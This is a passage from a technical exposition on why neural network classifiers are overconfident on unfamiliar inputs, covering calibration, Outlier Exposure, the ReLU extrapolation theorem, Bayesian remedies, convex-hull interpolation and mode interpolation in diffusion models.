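The scaling isn't needed to learn the task. When Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the weights, their networks generalised without first overfitting, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. The test problems were held-out sums with correct answers, so the experiment didn't measure how removing the scaling would affect confidence on undefined inputs.

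In practice, training usually limits the growth of the weights with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For ordinary gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. If we add 0.0005(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss of the two-weight network, w₁ settles at about 5.2 instead of growing forever. The penalty also pulls w₂ to zero, because w₂ doesn't affect the loss on the training examples, and the confidence at (0, 10) falls to 50%. Weight decay therefore acts even on directions that the training examples never use, but the confidence at (0.3, 2) remains above 80%.

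The optimiser also affects how the logits grow. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so even tiny gradients can produce full-sized steps and the logits' growth need not slow to a logarithmic rate. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam also didn't converge to the maximum-margin direction on a simple dataset. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated where the logits stop growing when Adam is combined with weight decay. The correct logit's lead over all the others combined settles near log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant that Adam adds to its divisor. The default ε of 10⁻⁸ gives 18.4, and networks trained on modular addition reached 17.9. Without weight decay, the lead kept rising.

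With a lead of 18.4, the wrong labels have a combined probability of about one in a hundred million. Barron and colleagues say such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Standard 32-bit code can also interfere at smaller leads, because it rounds the gradient of the correct logit to zero once the lead passes about 16.6.

### Calibration on familiar inputs

If training keeps raising confidence after accuracy has stopped improving much, the network should end up overconfident even on familiar images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) tested this by measuring calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, a calibrated network gets 80 right. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence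 was substantially higher than its accuracy.

Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider and as weight decay became weaker. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, greater confidence still lowers the training loss. This matches the gradient calculation, though they did not claim to have proved causation. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

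These measurements describe networks from 2017, and the well-calibrated LeNet shows that not all neural networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later work confirmed some of the findings, and cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the test data moved away from the training distribution.

Of the remedies Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling worked best on most datasets. It sets the softmax temperature using held-out familiar data. This reverses the kind of scaling that Prieto and colleagues describe and leaves every predicted label unchanged.

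A classifier that is overconfident on familiar data isn't necessarily overconfident on inputs that have no correct label. A standard calibration test contains only inputs that have one, so a digit classifier could pass it perfectly and still assign 99% to some digit for every picture of a shoe. Another could fail the test yet assign 10% to each digit for every shoe. Oversized logits may raise confidence on both kinds of input, but the test measures it only on digits.

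Overconfidence also doesn't determine how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. With two labels, doubling every logit raises every confidence that isn't exactly 50% but keeps the inputs ranked in the same order by confidence. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't change. With more labels, the ranking can change, and AUROC could rise or fall.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested how well a temperature chosen using familiar images works when OOD images are included. They tested each network on equal numbers of familiar and OOD images and counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was still 19.4 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network. Some of that gap was unavoidable, since the highest of ten softmax probabilities can't be below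 10%.

### Training on sample outliers

If undefined inputs get arbitrary outputs because they contribute no gradient, then giving some of them a gradient should help. Outlier Exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, is a direct test of this. Its penalty for outliers is a second cross-entropy term, with a target probability of 1/K for each of the K labels. For an outlier u, the gradient for label k's weight vector is

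(p_k − 1/K) u,

multiplied by a constant that sets how much the outliers count. This gradient is zero when all the logits are equal, so the new term, unlike the ordinary loss on separable data, has a minimum at finite logits.

In the two-weight network, the effect depends heavily on which outlier we add. With (0, 10) as the outlier, w₂ moves to zero and every point on the x₂ axis gets 50%. This doesn't limit w₁, because the outlier has x₁ = 0, so (0.3, 2) still gets 95.3% once w₁ reaches 10. Training on (0.3, 2) instead can make the prediction at (0, 10) far worse than it was with no outlier. Training can bring the logit at (0.3, 2) to zero by moving w₂ to −0.15w₁. When w₁ is 5, the point (0, 10) then has a logit of −7.5, and the network labels it B with 99.9% confidence.

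A deep network has many more ways to satisfy both terms, so whether the training generalises to other outliers has to be tested by experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues trained existing image classifiers for a few more passes with outliers added. For the CIFAR networks, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. They tested on separate OOD sets and did not tune the method to any of them.

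The average AUROC of softmax confidence over those sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The error rate on CIFAR-10 itself rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. Text classifiers also improved. For one trained on film reviews, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the average AUROC rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of outlier. Tiny ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes, and Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The networks for both datasets trained on outliers from a larger version of ImageNet.

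| Familiar images | Unseen OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Icons and emojis | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random noise | 33.7% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

Outlier Exposure made the house-number network better at flagging emojis, even though its training outliers were mostly natural photographs. Before Outlier Exposure, the Tiny ImageNet network was usually more confident about random noise than about its own test images. Training on photographs reduced that problem but did not eliminate it. But the method hardly helped when the new classes resembled the familiar ones. A CIFAR-100 network was not usefully less confident about CIFAR-10 classes than about its own, and the Places365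 network could barely distinguish 69 new kinds of scene from those it was trained on.

The architecture and the softmax layer stayed the same, so the large gains are good evidence that missing supervision is one cause of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, though they don't show that it is the only one. The failures on similar classes may mean that the outliers contained too few comparable examples, or that the network's features did not distinguish the new classes well enough for an output layer to use the difference.

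Results also depended on how varied and realistic the outliers were. When the outliers were familiar images with random noise added, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, images generated to lie near the classifier's boundaries raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real, varied images raised it to 97.2%. Variety mattered more than quantity, and using 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as using more. With outliers from CIFAR-100, going from 10 to 30 classes clearly improved detection for the CIFAR-10 network, but classes beyond 50 added almost nothing.

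Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a reject class did worse than uniform targets, even with outliers in the training data. In Shah's comparison the reject class did better, perhaps because apple leaves are unusually easy to separate from everything else.

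## Why confidence can grow without limit far from the data

Outlier Exposure trains a network's response to the outliers it uses and, at best, to similar inputs. Much further away, the response depends on what kind of function the layers can compute. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, which make confidence approach 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

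### A function made of affine pieces

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its sum forward unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, every layer is affine, and so is the whole network. Its logits are then

z = Vx + a,

where V has one row of weights for each label and a has one constant for each label. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. N units have at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Networks with convolutions, residual connections and max pooling have the same form.

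For example, the function max(x, 0) − 2max(x − 1, 0) is zero for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls with a slope of −1 for all larger x. If all the training data lay between 0 and 2, they would influence the slope beyond x = 1, and the function would keep that slope even at x = 1,000.

When the input has many dimensions, we can follow a ray, the points αx for a fixed input x and a growing number α. The regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

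### The theorem and its proof

If no region's matrix V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some label at αx approaches 100% as α grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

Once the ray has entered its last region, the logit of label i at αx is

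α(v_i · x) + a_i,

where v_i is the label's row of V. Every logit now changes at a constant rate, v_i · x. If k is the label with the highest rate, its lead over label i is

α(v_k − v_i) · x + a_k − a_i.

The first term grows in proportion to α, so the constants soon become negligible. The confidence is 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−lead) over the other labels. As α grows, each exponential shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches 1.

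The proof fails if two labels tie for the highest rate. If their rows differ, a tie requires x to lie on a particular plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in many dimensions). The theorem covers "almost every" input because finitely many such planes have no volume. If two rows were identical, the two labels could keep a constant difference forever. Hein and colleagues thought this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, as happens in a region where every unit of the last hidden layer is off. They had no method for training a network to have such regions everywhere far from the data.

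The two-weight network has no hidden units, so the whole plane is one region, with weight rows (5, 0.1) for A and (0, 0) for B. The network gives A a probability of 99.3% at (1, 0). At (4, 0) the logit is 20, and B's probability is about two in a billion. Confidence also grows along x₂, although the training data never varied in that direction and w₂ still has its starting value. A's probability rises from 73.1% at (0, 10) to 99.995% at (0, 100). Confidence doesn't grow along the line 5x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0, where A and B get 50% each at any distance.

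A higher softmax temperature only makes confidence grow more slowly with distance. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the confidence at (4, 0) to 88%, but the logit at (40, 0) is then 20, the same as the original logit at (4, 0). A confidence threshold can't filter out these distant inputs either, because the network's confidence on them is high.

Softmax alone doesn't cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to a training point. Far from the data, all these terms approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal and softmax gives each of K labels a probability close to 1/K. For our two training points, we could give each label the logit 5exp(−d²), where d is the distance to that label's point. This classifier gives A a probability of 99.3% at (1, 0), as before, but 51.0%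 at (0.3, 2) and 50.0% at (4, 0).

### Training on noise and on the worst points near it

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which it always did. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. All the networks were trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, but this did not prevent the high confidence.

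Their remedy resembles Outlier Exposure, but uses artificial noise instead of real photographs. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurred it and restored the contrast. Half of each training batch was noise images, and for these images the loss penalised the highest log probability the network gave to any label.

Low confidence on a noise image doesn't guarantee low confidence on similar images. A second version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore searches around each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, then trains the network to be less confident on the image it finds. The search takes 40 gradient steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. Testing used a stronger search, with 200 steps.

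| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst points found near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Training on noise lowered confidence on new noise to 10%, the minimum possible with ten labels, but confidence at points near the noise was still close to 100%. ACET largely corrected this without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. Both methods also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, though neither used them in training. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms, which more closely resemble the CIFAR-10 photographs.

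The MNIST results were similar. ACET cut average confidence from 65.4% to 23.9% on pictures of clothing, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on handwritten letters. Some of the remaining confidence on letters is reasonable, since a handwritten "o" can be identical to a zero.

ACET networks still have ReLU units, so the theorem still applies to them, and training can push the high-confidence region further out without removing it. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

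### An extra class that outgrows the others

Removing it requires a change to the formula for the output. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), which the discussion of reject classes mentioned, does this with an extra label. If h is the feature vector from the last hidden layer, an ordinary label has the logit w · h + b. The extra label has

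v · h² + b′,

where h² squares each coordinate of h and every weight in v must be positive.

If r is the length of h, an ordinary logit can't exceed |w|r + b. The extra logit is at least mr² + b′, where m is the smallest weight in v. An ordinary label's lead over the extra one is therefore at most

|w|r − mr² + b − b′,

which can never exceed |w|²/(4m) + b − b′, however long h is. A finite lead means a probability below 100%, so no ordinary label can approach certainty for any input. In a ReLU network whose feature vector keeps growing along a ray, the lead eventually becomes negative without limit and the extra label gets practically all the probability.

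We can add such a label, "neither", to the two-weight network by using x itself as the feature vector and setting the extra logit to 3(x₁² + x₂²) − 10. At (1, 0) that logit is −7, and A's probability stays at 99.3%. At (4, 0) the logits of A, B and "neither" are 20, 0 and 38, so "neither" gets almost all the probability. At (0.3, 2) "neither" gets 60%. We picked the numbers in the extra logit by hand, whereas *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* trains the extra label on 300,000 unrelated images. The guarantee far from the data holds however the network is trained, as long as the weights in v stay positive.

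### Averaging over the last layer's weights

Another approach keeps the original labels but uses a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many weight settings compatible with the data instead of relying on one. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two labels, doing this in the last layer alone can be enough to limit confidence far from the data.

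They used a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It replaces the trained weights with a bell-shaped distribution centred on them. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise the loss, and wide where the data hardly constrain them. For an input whose logit has mean m and standard deviation s under this distribution, the averaged probability is approximately the sigmoid of

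m / √(1 + πs²/8).

Far along a ray, m and s both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. The confidence therefore can't exceed the sigmoid of |μ| / √(πλ/8), where μ is the vector of average weights and λ is the smallest variance in any direction. Averaging doesn't change any predicted label, because the formula preserves the sign of m.

Suppose w₁ and w₂ vary independently around 5 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 5. Far out on the x₁ axis, each sampled network gives A nearly 100% if its w₁ is positive and nearly 0% if it is negative. Since w₁ is positive in about 84% of the samples, the average approaches 84% instead of 100%. Far out on the x₂ axis, the average approaches 51%, because w₂ is almost as likely to be negative as positive. But confidence at the training point (1, 0) also falls, from 99.3% to about 83%.

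Kristiadi and colleagues observed the same trade-off. On two hard-to-distinguish classes from CIFAR-10, averaging lowered confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise scaled by 100, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar images. They used both unscaled noise and familiar images to choose the width of the prior distribution, which controls this trade-off.

They proved the bound only for two labels. With more labels, last-layer averaging usually worked. For CIFAR-10, confidence on noise scaled by a factor of 2,000 fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. But on the ten digits of MNIST, confidence fell only from 100.0% to 99.9%. An approximation covering all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered it to 55.6%. Even with two labels, a limit below 100% can still be very high if the weights vary little.

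The limit exists because the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function, equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The logit's standard deviation then grows faster than its mean, so the network becomes maximally uncertain far from the data while its predictions near the data keep their accuracy.

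### When one piece dominates a smooth layer

A related result covers layers that are smooth instead of exactly affine in pieces. A log-sum-exp layer combines N affine functions z₁ to z_N into

f = ε log(exp(z₁/ε) + … + exp(z_N/ε)).

As ε approaches zero, f approaches the largest of them. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, relate this formula to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a differential equation from classical mechanics. They also prove that if the largest affine function leads the next by Δ, f differs from it by at most

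ε log(1 + (N − 1)exp(−Δ/ε)).

The proof factors the largest exponential out of the sum and bounds each remaining term by exp(−Δ/ε). The error is then at most ε(N − 1)exp(−Δ/ε), so it shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. With 1,000 pieces and ε = 1, a gap of 20 leaves an error of about two millionths. The layer extends one affine function, whether or not any training data lie nearby.

If the affine functions are a classifier's logits and ε is 1, f is the energy score, and the error is near zero exactly when the softmax confidence is near 100%. The theorem for ReLU networks explains why the gap should be large, which the bound does not.

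One piece doesn't always dominate when the input is far from all the layer's support points, which can be calculated from its weights, although Miñoza and colleagues also claim that it does. For example, if the support points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and have equal standing, the input (0, 100) is far from both, but the two affine functions are equal there and f exceeds each of them by ε log 2.

They informally call this extrapolation "hallucination" and distinguish it from what language models do on inputs like their training data. A language model that invents someone's date of birth, for example, may be answering an ordinary question. They also note the link to the energy score, which treats an input as more familiar as its top logit grows.

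### Pixels and tokens have limits

The main objection to using the theorem to explain everyday overconfidence is that the unfamiliar inputs a network receives in practice aren't produced by scaling. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. A language model's input vectors are bounded too, because its vocabulary is finite.

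Many networks also limit the size of their features. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, rescales each feature vector to a standard size. The paper on the extra class points out that the logits computed afterwards stay bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. It could still reach 99.99%, since the bound depends on the weights. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits because it uses fixed statistics from the training data, which don't shrink an extreme input to a normal size.

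Hein and colleagues partly answered the objection by clipping their scaled noise back to valid pixel values. The ordinary networks still gave over 95% confidence on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, so bounded pixels don't prevent extreme confidence. But these images, though valid inputs, aren't typical ones. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the pixel values end up at their maximum, leaving a nearly white image with scattered darker dots.

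Networks are much less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than the theorem's limit. The plain MNIST network's average confidence was 65.4% on clothing images and 99.1% on digits, and using confidence to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 97.2%. If the clothing images lay far out along the theorem's rays, the network's confidence on them should have been close to 100%.

Methods that prevent high confidence far from the training data don't reliably prevent it on ordinary OOD images. The paper on the extra class compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. The table gives the share of OOD inputs that each method wrongly accepted.

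| Method | Noise scaled by 10,000 | Six OOD sets with normal pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary reject class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Density model fitted to the features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% |

Outlier Exposure failed completely on the scaled noise but did well on normal images, while the density model did the reverse. On normal images, the squared features gave no advantage over an ordinary reject class, so the training outliers probably account for most of the improvement there. Last-layer averaging also helped more on scaled noise than on normal images. For CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 10.9% to 100.0% on noise scaled by 2,000, but only from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers.

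The theorem applies more directly to inputs with no natural maximum, such as sensor readings or sums of money. Its argument holds along a ray from any point, not just the origin, so it also covers a record in which one number grows while the others stay the same. For example, entering a weight in grams instead of kilograms makes that number 1,000 times larger, and a ReLU classifier may respond with near certainty. For photographs and text, the theorem shows a real weakness in the architecture but gives no estimate of what share of failures comes from extrapolation.

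## What interpolation means in many dimensions, and what lies between training points

Whether a network is extrapolating depends on where its training data end, and researchers disagree about that. A common account is that neural networks interpolate, filling the gaps between training examples with blends of the nearby answers, even where no blend is valid. The forum post *The Extrapolation Problem* gives a popular version, in which networks do well in an "interpolation zone" around the training data and break down outside it. Testing this account requires defining which inputs count as "between" training examples.

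### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are zero or positive and sum to one. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those corners. For the two-weight network's training points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it is the line segment between them. In the geometric sense, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates when it lies outside.

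A point in the hull is not always a sensible input. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, so the hull of a photograph collection contains many images that have no correct label.

Researchers also use "interpolation" to mean fitting every training example perfectly, regardless of where new inputs lie. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, warn against confusing the two senses. They point out that networks can fit randomly labelled images almost perfectly and then do no better than guessing on new ones, so a perfect fit doesn't determine how a network behaves between its training points.

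### How many examples it takes to surround a new one

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with any realistic amount of data, a new point in more than about 100 dimensions almost never falls inside the hull. One theorem they cite covers N training samples and a new point that all come from the same d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent standard normal number. The probability that the new point lies outside the hull is exactly

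2(b_{d−1} + b_{d−3} + …),

where b_k is the number of ways to choose k of the N samples, multiplied by two integrals over the normal distribution. In one dimension the formula reduces to 2/(N + 1), which is easy to check: the new point lies outside only if it is the largest or the smallest of the N + 1 numbers.

For 100 dimensions, a simpler argument gives the sample size. Suppose the new point lies at distance r from the centre, on a flat boundary at right angles to the line from the centre. If no training sample lies beyond the boundary, no weighted average of the samples does either, and the new point is outside the hull. Each sample lies beyond the boundary with probability q, the chance that a standard normal number exceeds r. The chance that at least one of N samples lies beyond it is at most Nq, so an even chance of surrounding the new point requires at least 1/(2q) samples. Pafis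 (2026), in *Cramér transform, half-space depth and threshold phenomena for convex bodies*, quotes a theorem showing that (3d + 1)/q samples are enough, where d is the number of dimensions.

A typical point lies at a distance of about √d, because each of its d squared coordinates averages one.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Chance q | Samples needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 640 to 40,000 |
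| 30 | 5.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 23 million to 4 billion |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²² to 4 × 10²⁵ |

With 1.3 million samples, the number of photographs in ImageNet, a typical point in 100 dimensions has at most about one chance in 10¹⁷ of falling inside the hull.

For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d samples, about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions. With fewer samples, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull. Their theorem also states that with more samples, the point almost surely falls inside, but this conflicts with a proof by Pafis. He shows that the logarithm of the number of samples needed to enclose a typical point in a ball grows at least in proportion to d log d, while the logarithm of their threshold grows only roughly in proportion to d. Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion, because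 enclosing a new point then takes even more data.

### Test images outside the hull

Images aren't Gaussian, and they may occupy a small, simple part of pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this would help by sampling points along a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The curve's low dimension did not help, because the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. When they kept the data in a flat four-dimensional space and added further dimensions around it, the number of samples needed did not grow.

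They then measured what share of test images fall inside the hull of the training images when each image is reduced to fewer dimensions, either by keeping only a patch of pixels from its centre or by smoothing and shrinking the whole image. For MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, this share fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and became negligible well before the full number of pixels.

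The same happened with features. The next table shows the share of test images inside the hull for random weighted sums of the pixels and for features from ResNet18, a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both give 512 numbers for each image, and the researchers picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random.

| Images | Pixel sums: 10 | 20 | 30 | ResNet18 features: 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
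| MNIST | 83% | 12% | 0% | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% | 41% | 15% | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 48% | 22% | 90% | 26% | 1% |

ResNet18 classifies ImageNet photographs well, yet when only 30 of its 512 features are considered, just 1% of the test photographs lie inside the convex hull of the training photographs. A ResNet18 with random weights gave similar figures for CIFAR and ImageNet, so training had not made new images more likely to fall inside the hull.

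Yousefzadeh and Mollick also found every CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull, both in pixel space and in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of a residual network. The distances in pixel space were modest, ranging from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaging 10%, but they mattered for the images' content. When the researchers replaced each test image with the nearest point of the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Those points are blends of training images, and most look vague and ambiguous. The network was therefore much more accurate outside the hull than on its surface, the reverse of what the popular account predicts.

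### A smaller space within the last hidden layer

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but argues that it is applied to the wrong space. For example, a new point halfway along a quarter-circle lies between training examples at the two ends if we describe points by their angle. With two coordinates instead, the new point lies outside the examples' hull, which is the straight line joining them. A hidden layer with 128 units might similarly contain a curved surface that a few numbers can describe.

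To look for such a surface, he trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructs the activations from those numbers. He fed the reconstructed activations to the original output layer. If accuracy stayed the same, the compressed numbers had kept the information needed for classification.

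Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers. With 16, about half of the test images fell inside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare how well being in the hull and distance from the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance was the better predictor. Its effect was fairly consistent across datasets and networks, except for the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, which were not very accurate. The effect of being in the hull was unreliable.

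Yousefzadeh and Mollick had dismissed the idea that test images fall inside the hull in some feature space, saying there was no evidence for such a space. These experiments provide some evidence, but the autoencoder constructed the space after training, and a nonlinear change of coordinates can move points into or out of a hull. Whether networks interpolate therefore depends on which coordinates we choose.

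None of these definitions explains why networks answer confidently on inputs that have no correct label. In pixel space, a test digit and a shoe are both outside the hull of the training digits, so extrapolation can't explain why the network handles the digit well and the shoe badly. Distance is more informative, since Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that distance from the hull of MNIST separates most MNIST test images from CIFAR-10 photographs. But an ordinary classifier's confidence doesn't necessarily fall as that distance grows. Bonnasse-Gahot's distances predict accuracy on images with a correct label, but he did not measure confidence on images without one.

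### Confidence along the line between two classes

To find out what a classifier does between examples, we can follow its confidence from one class to the other. In the two-weight network, every point on the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) has x₂ = 0, so its logit is w₁x₁. Confidence reaches 90% when the logit reaches log 9, or 2.197, in either direction. The network is therefore less than 90% confident only where x₁ lies between −2.197/w₁ and 2.197/w₁. The whole path has length 2, so the share of it below 90% is

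2.197 / w₁.

This holds as long as w₁ is at least 2.197. With a smaller w₁, no point on the path exceeds 90%.

| w₁ | Share of the path below 90% | Confidence at the midpoint | Confidence at (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 20 | 11% | 50% | 98.2% |

The point (0.2, 0) is a blend of 60% of the A example and 40% of the B example. With w₁ = 5, the network's probabilities roughly match that mixture. With w₁ = 20, the network assigns A a probability of 98.2%. Without weight decay, w₁ keeps growing during training, so the probabilities change more and more abruptly between the classes, and most inputs there get a confident label even though no training example lies near them.

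The same calculation applies to the output layer of a deep network when there are only two labels. Logits change at a constant rate along a straight line in feature space, so if each label's logit leads by g at its own end, the top probability is below 90% on 2.197/g of the line. With more labels, the middle of the line can get a label that belongs to neither end. Suppose the logits for three labels are (10, 0, 6) at one end and (0, 10, 6) at the other. Halfway, they are (5, 5, 6), and the third label has the highest probability, 57.6%. A straight line between two images in pixel space usually becomes a curve in feature space, and the most probable label may change several times along it.

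Training can directly supervise the network's output on the path between training points. Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention a method that trains on weighted averages of two or three images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. If we train the two-weight network on every blend of its two examples, w₁ settles at about 2.6. The network then gives its training points 93% confidence and stays below 90% on about 85% of the path between them. Training on blends makes the output change gradually along the path, but it doesn't supervise the output for inputs that aren't blends of training examples, such as a shoe.

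### Random directions in many dimensions

The toy network has only two dimensions, which makes it unusually easy for an arbitrary input to have a high cosine with a label's weight vector, and so a high logit. In d dimensions, the squares of a direction's cosines with d perpendicular axes sum to one. For a random direction, symmetry makes the average square 1/d for each axis, so a typical cosine has size

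1/√d.

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a typical size of 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.044 in 512, the size of ResNet18's last hidden layer. Suppose the length of the feature vector times the length of each class's weight vector is 15, so that each logit is 15 times the cosine between them. If a familiar input has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class's weight vector and zero with nine others, its top logit is 12 and its confidence is 99.99%. A feature vector of the same length in a random direction has logits of typical size 0.66, and its confidence is only about 20%. In this respect, having many dimensions reduces overconfidence, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to every class's weight vector.

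A longer feature vector can undo this protection because it multiplies all the logits, and a ReLU network can produce one far from its data. The protection can also fail because real inputs don't produce feature vectors in random directions. The earlier layers transform every input in ways that suited the training data, and if the features vary along only a few directions, the number of units overstates the number of dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks had 128 units but needed only about eight numbers. In eight dimensions a typical cosine is 0.35, and with the lengths above, the logits would have a typical size of 5.3, enough for high confidence. He measured this on familiar images, though, and unfamiliar ones may activate the layer differently.

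### Generators that produce blends

A classifier still outputs a label for an input between two classes, so blending shows only in the probabilities. An image generator's blends can be visible in the image. A diffusion model, for example, starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a neural network to calculate each one. Every run starts from noise like the noise in training, so the model doesn't receive undefined inputs as a classifier does. It can still produce undefined outputs, meaning images of a kind that could not have occurred in the training data.

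Aithal, Maini and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), using data that form separate clusters, called modes. In the simplest experiment, the data were single numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, and each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and generated 100 million new ones. A small share fell in the gaps between the clusters, where the true distribution has almost no probability. Training on more data or taking more steps made such samples rarer. So did moving the third cluster from 3 to 4, which widened one gap.

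With 25 clusters in a two-dimensional square grid, the blends lay only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers rotated the grid to stand on one corner, the blends followed the rotated grid lines and did not appear between clusters further apart along the horizontal axis.

The toy example explains how a generator produces such blends. Take just the two training values 1 and −1, and add noise with standard deviation s. Given a noisy value x, the probability that it started at 1 is

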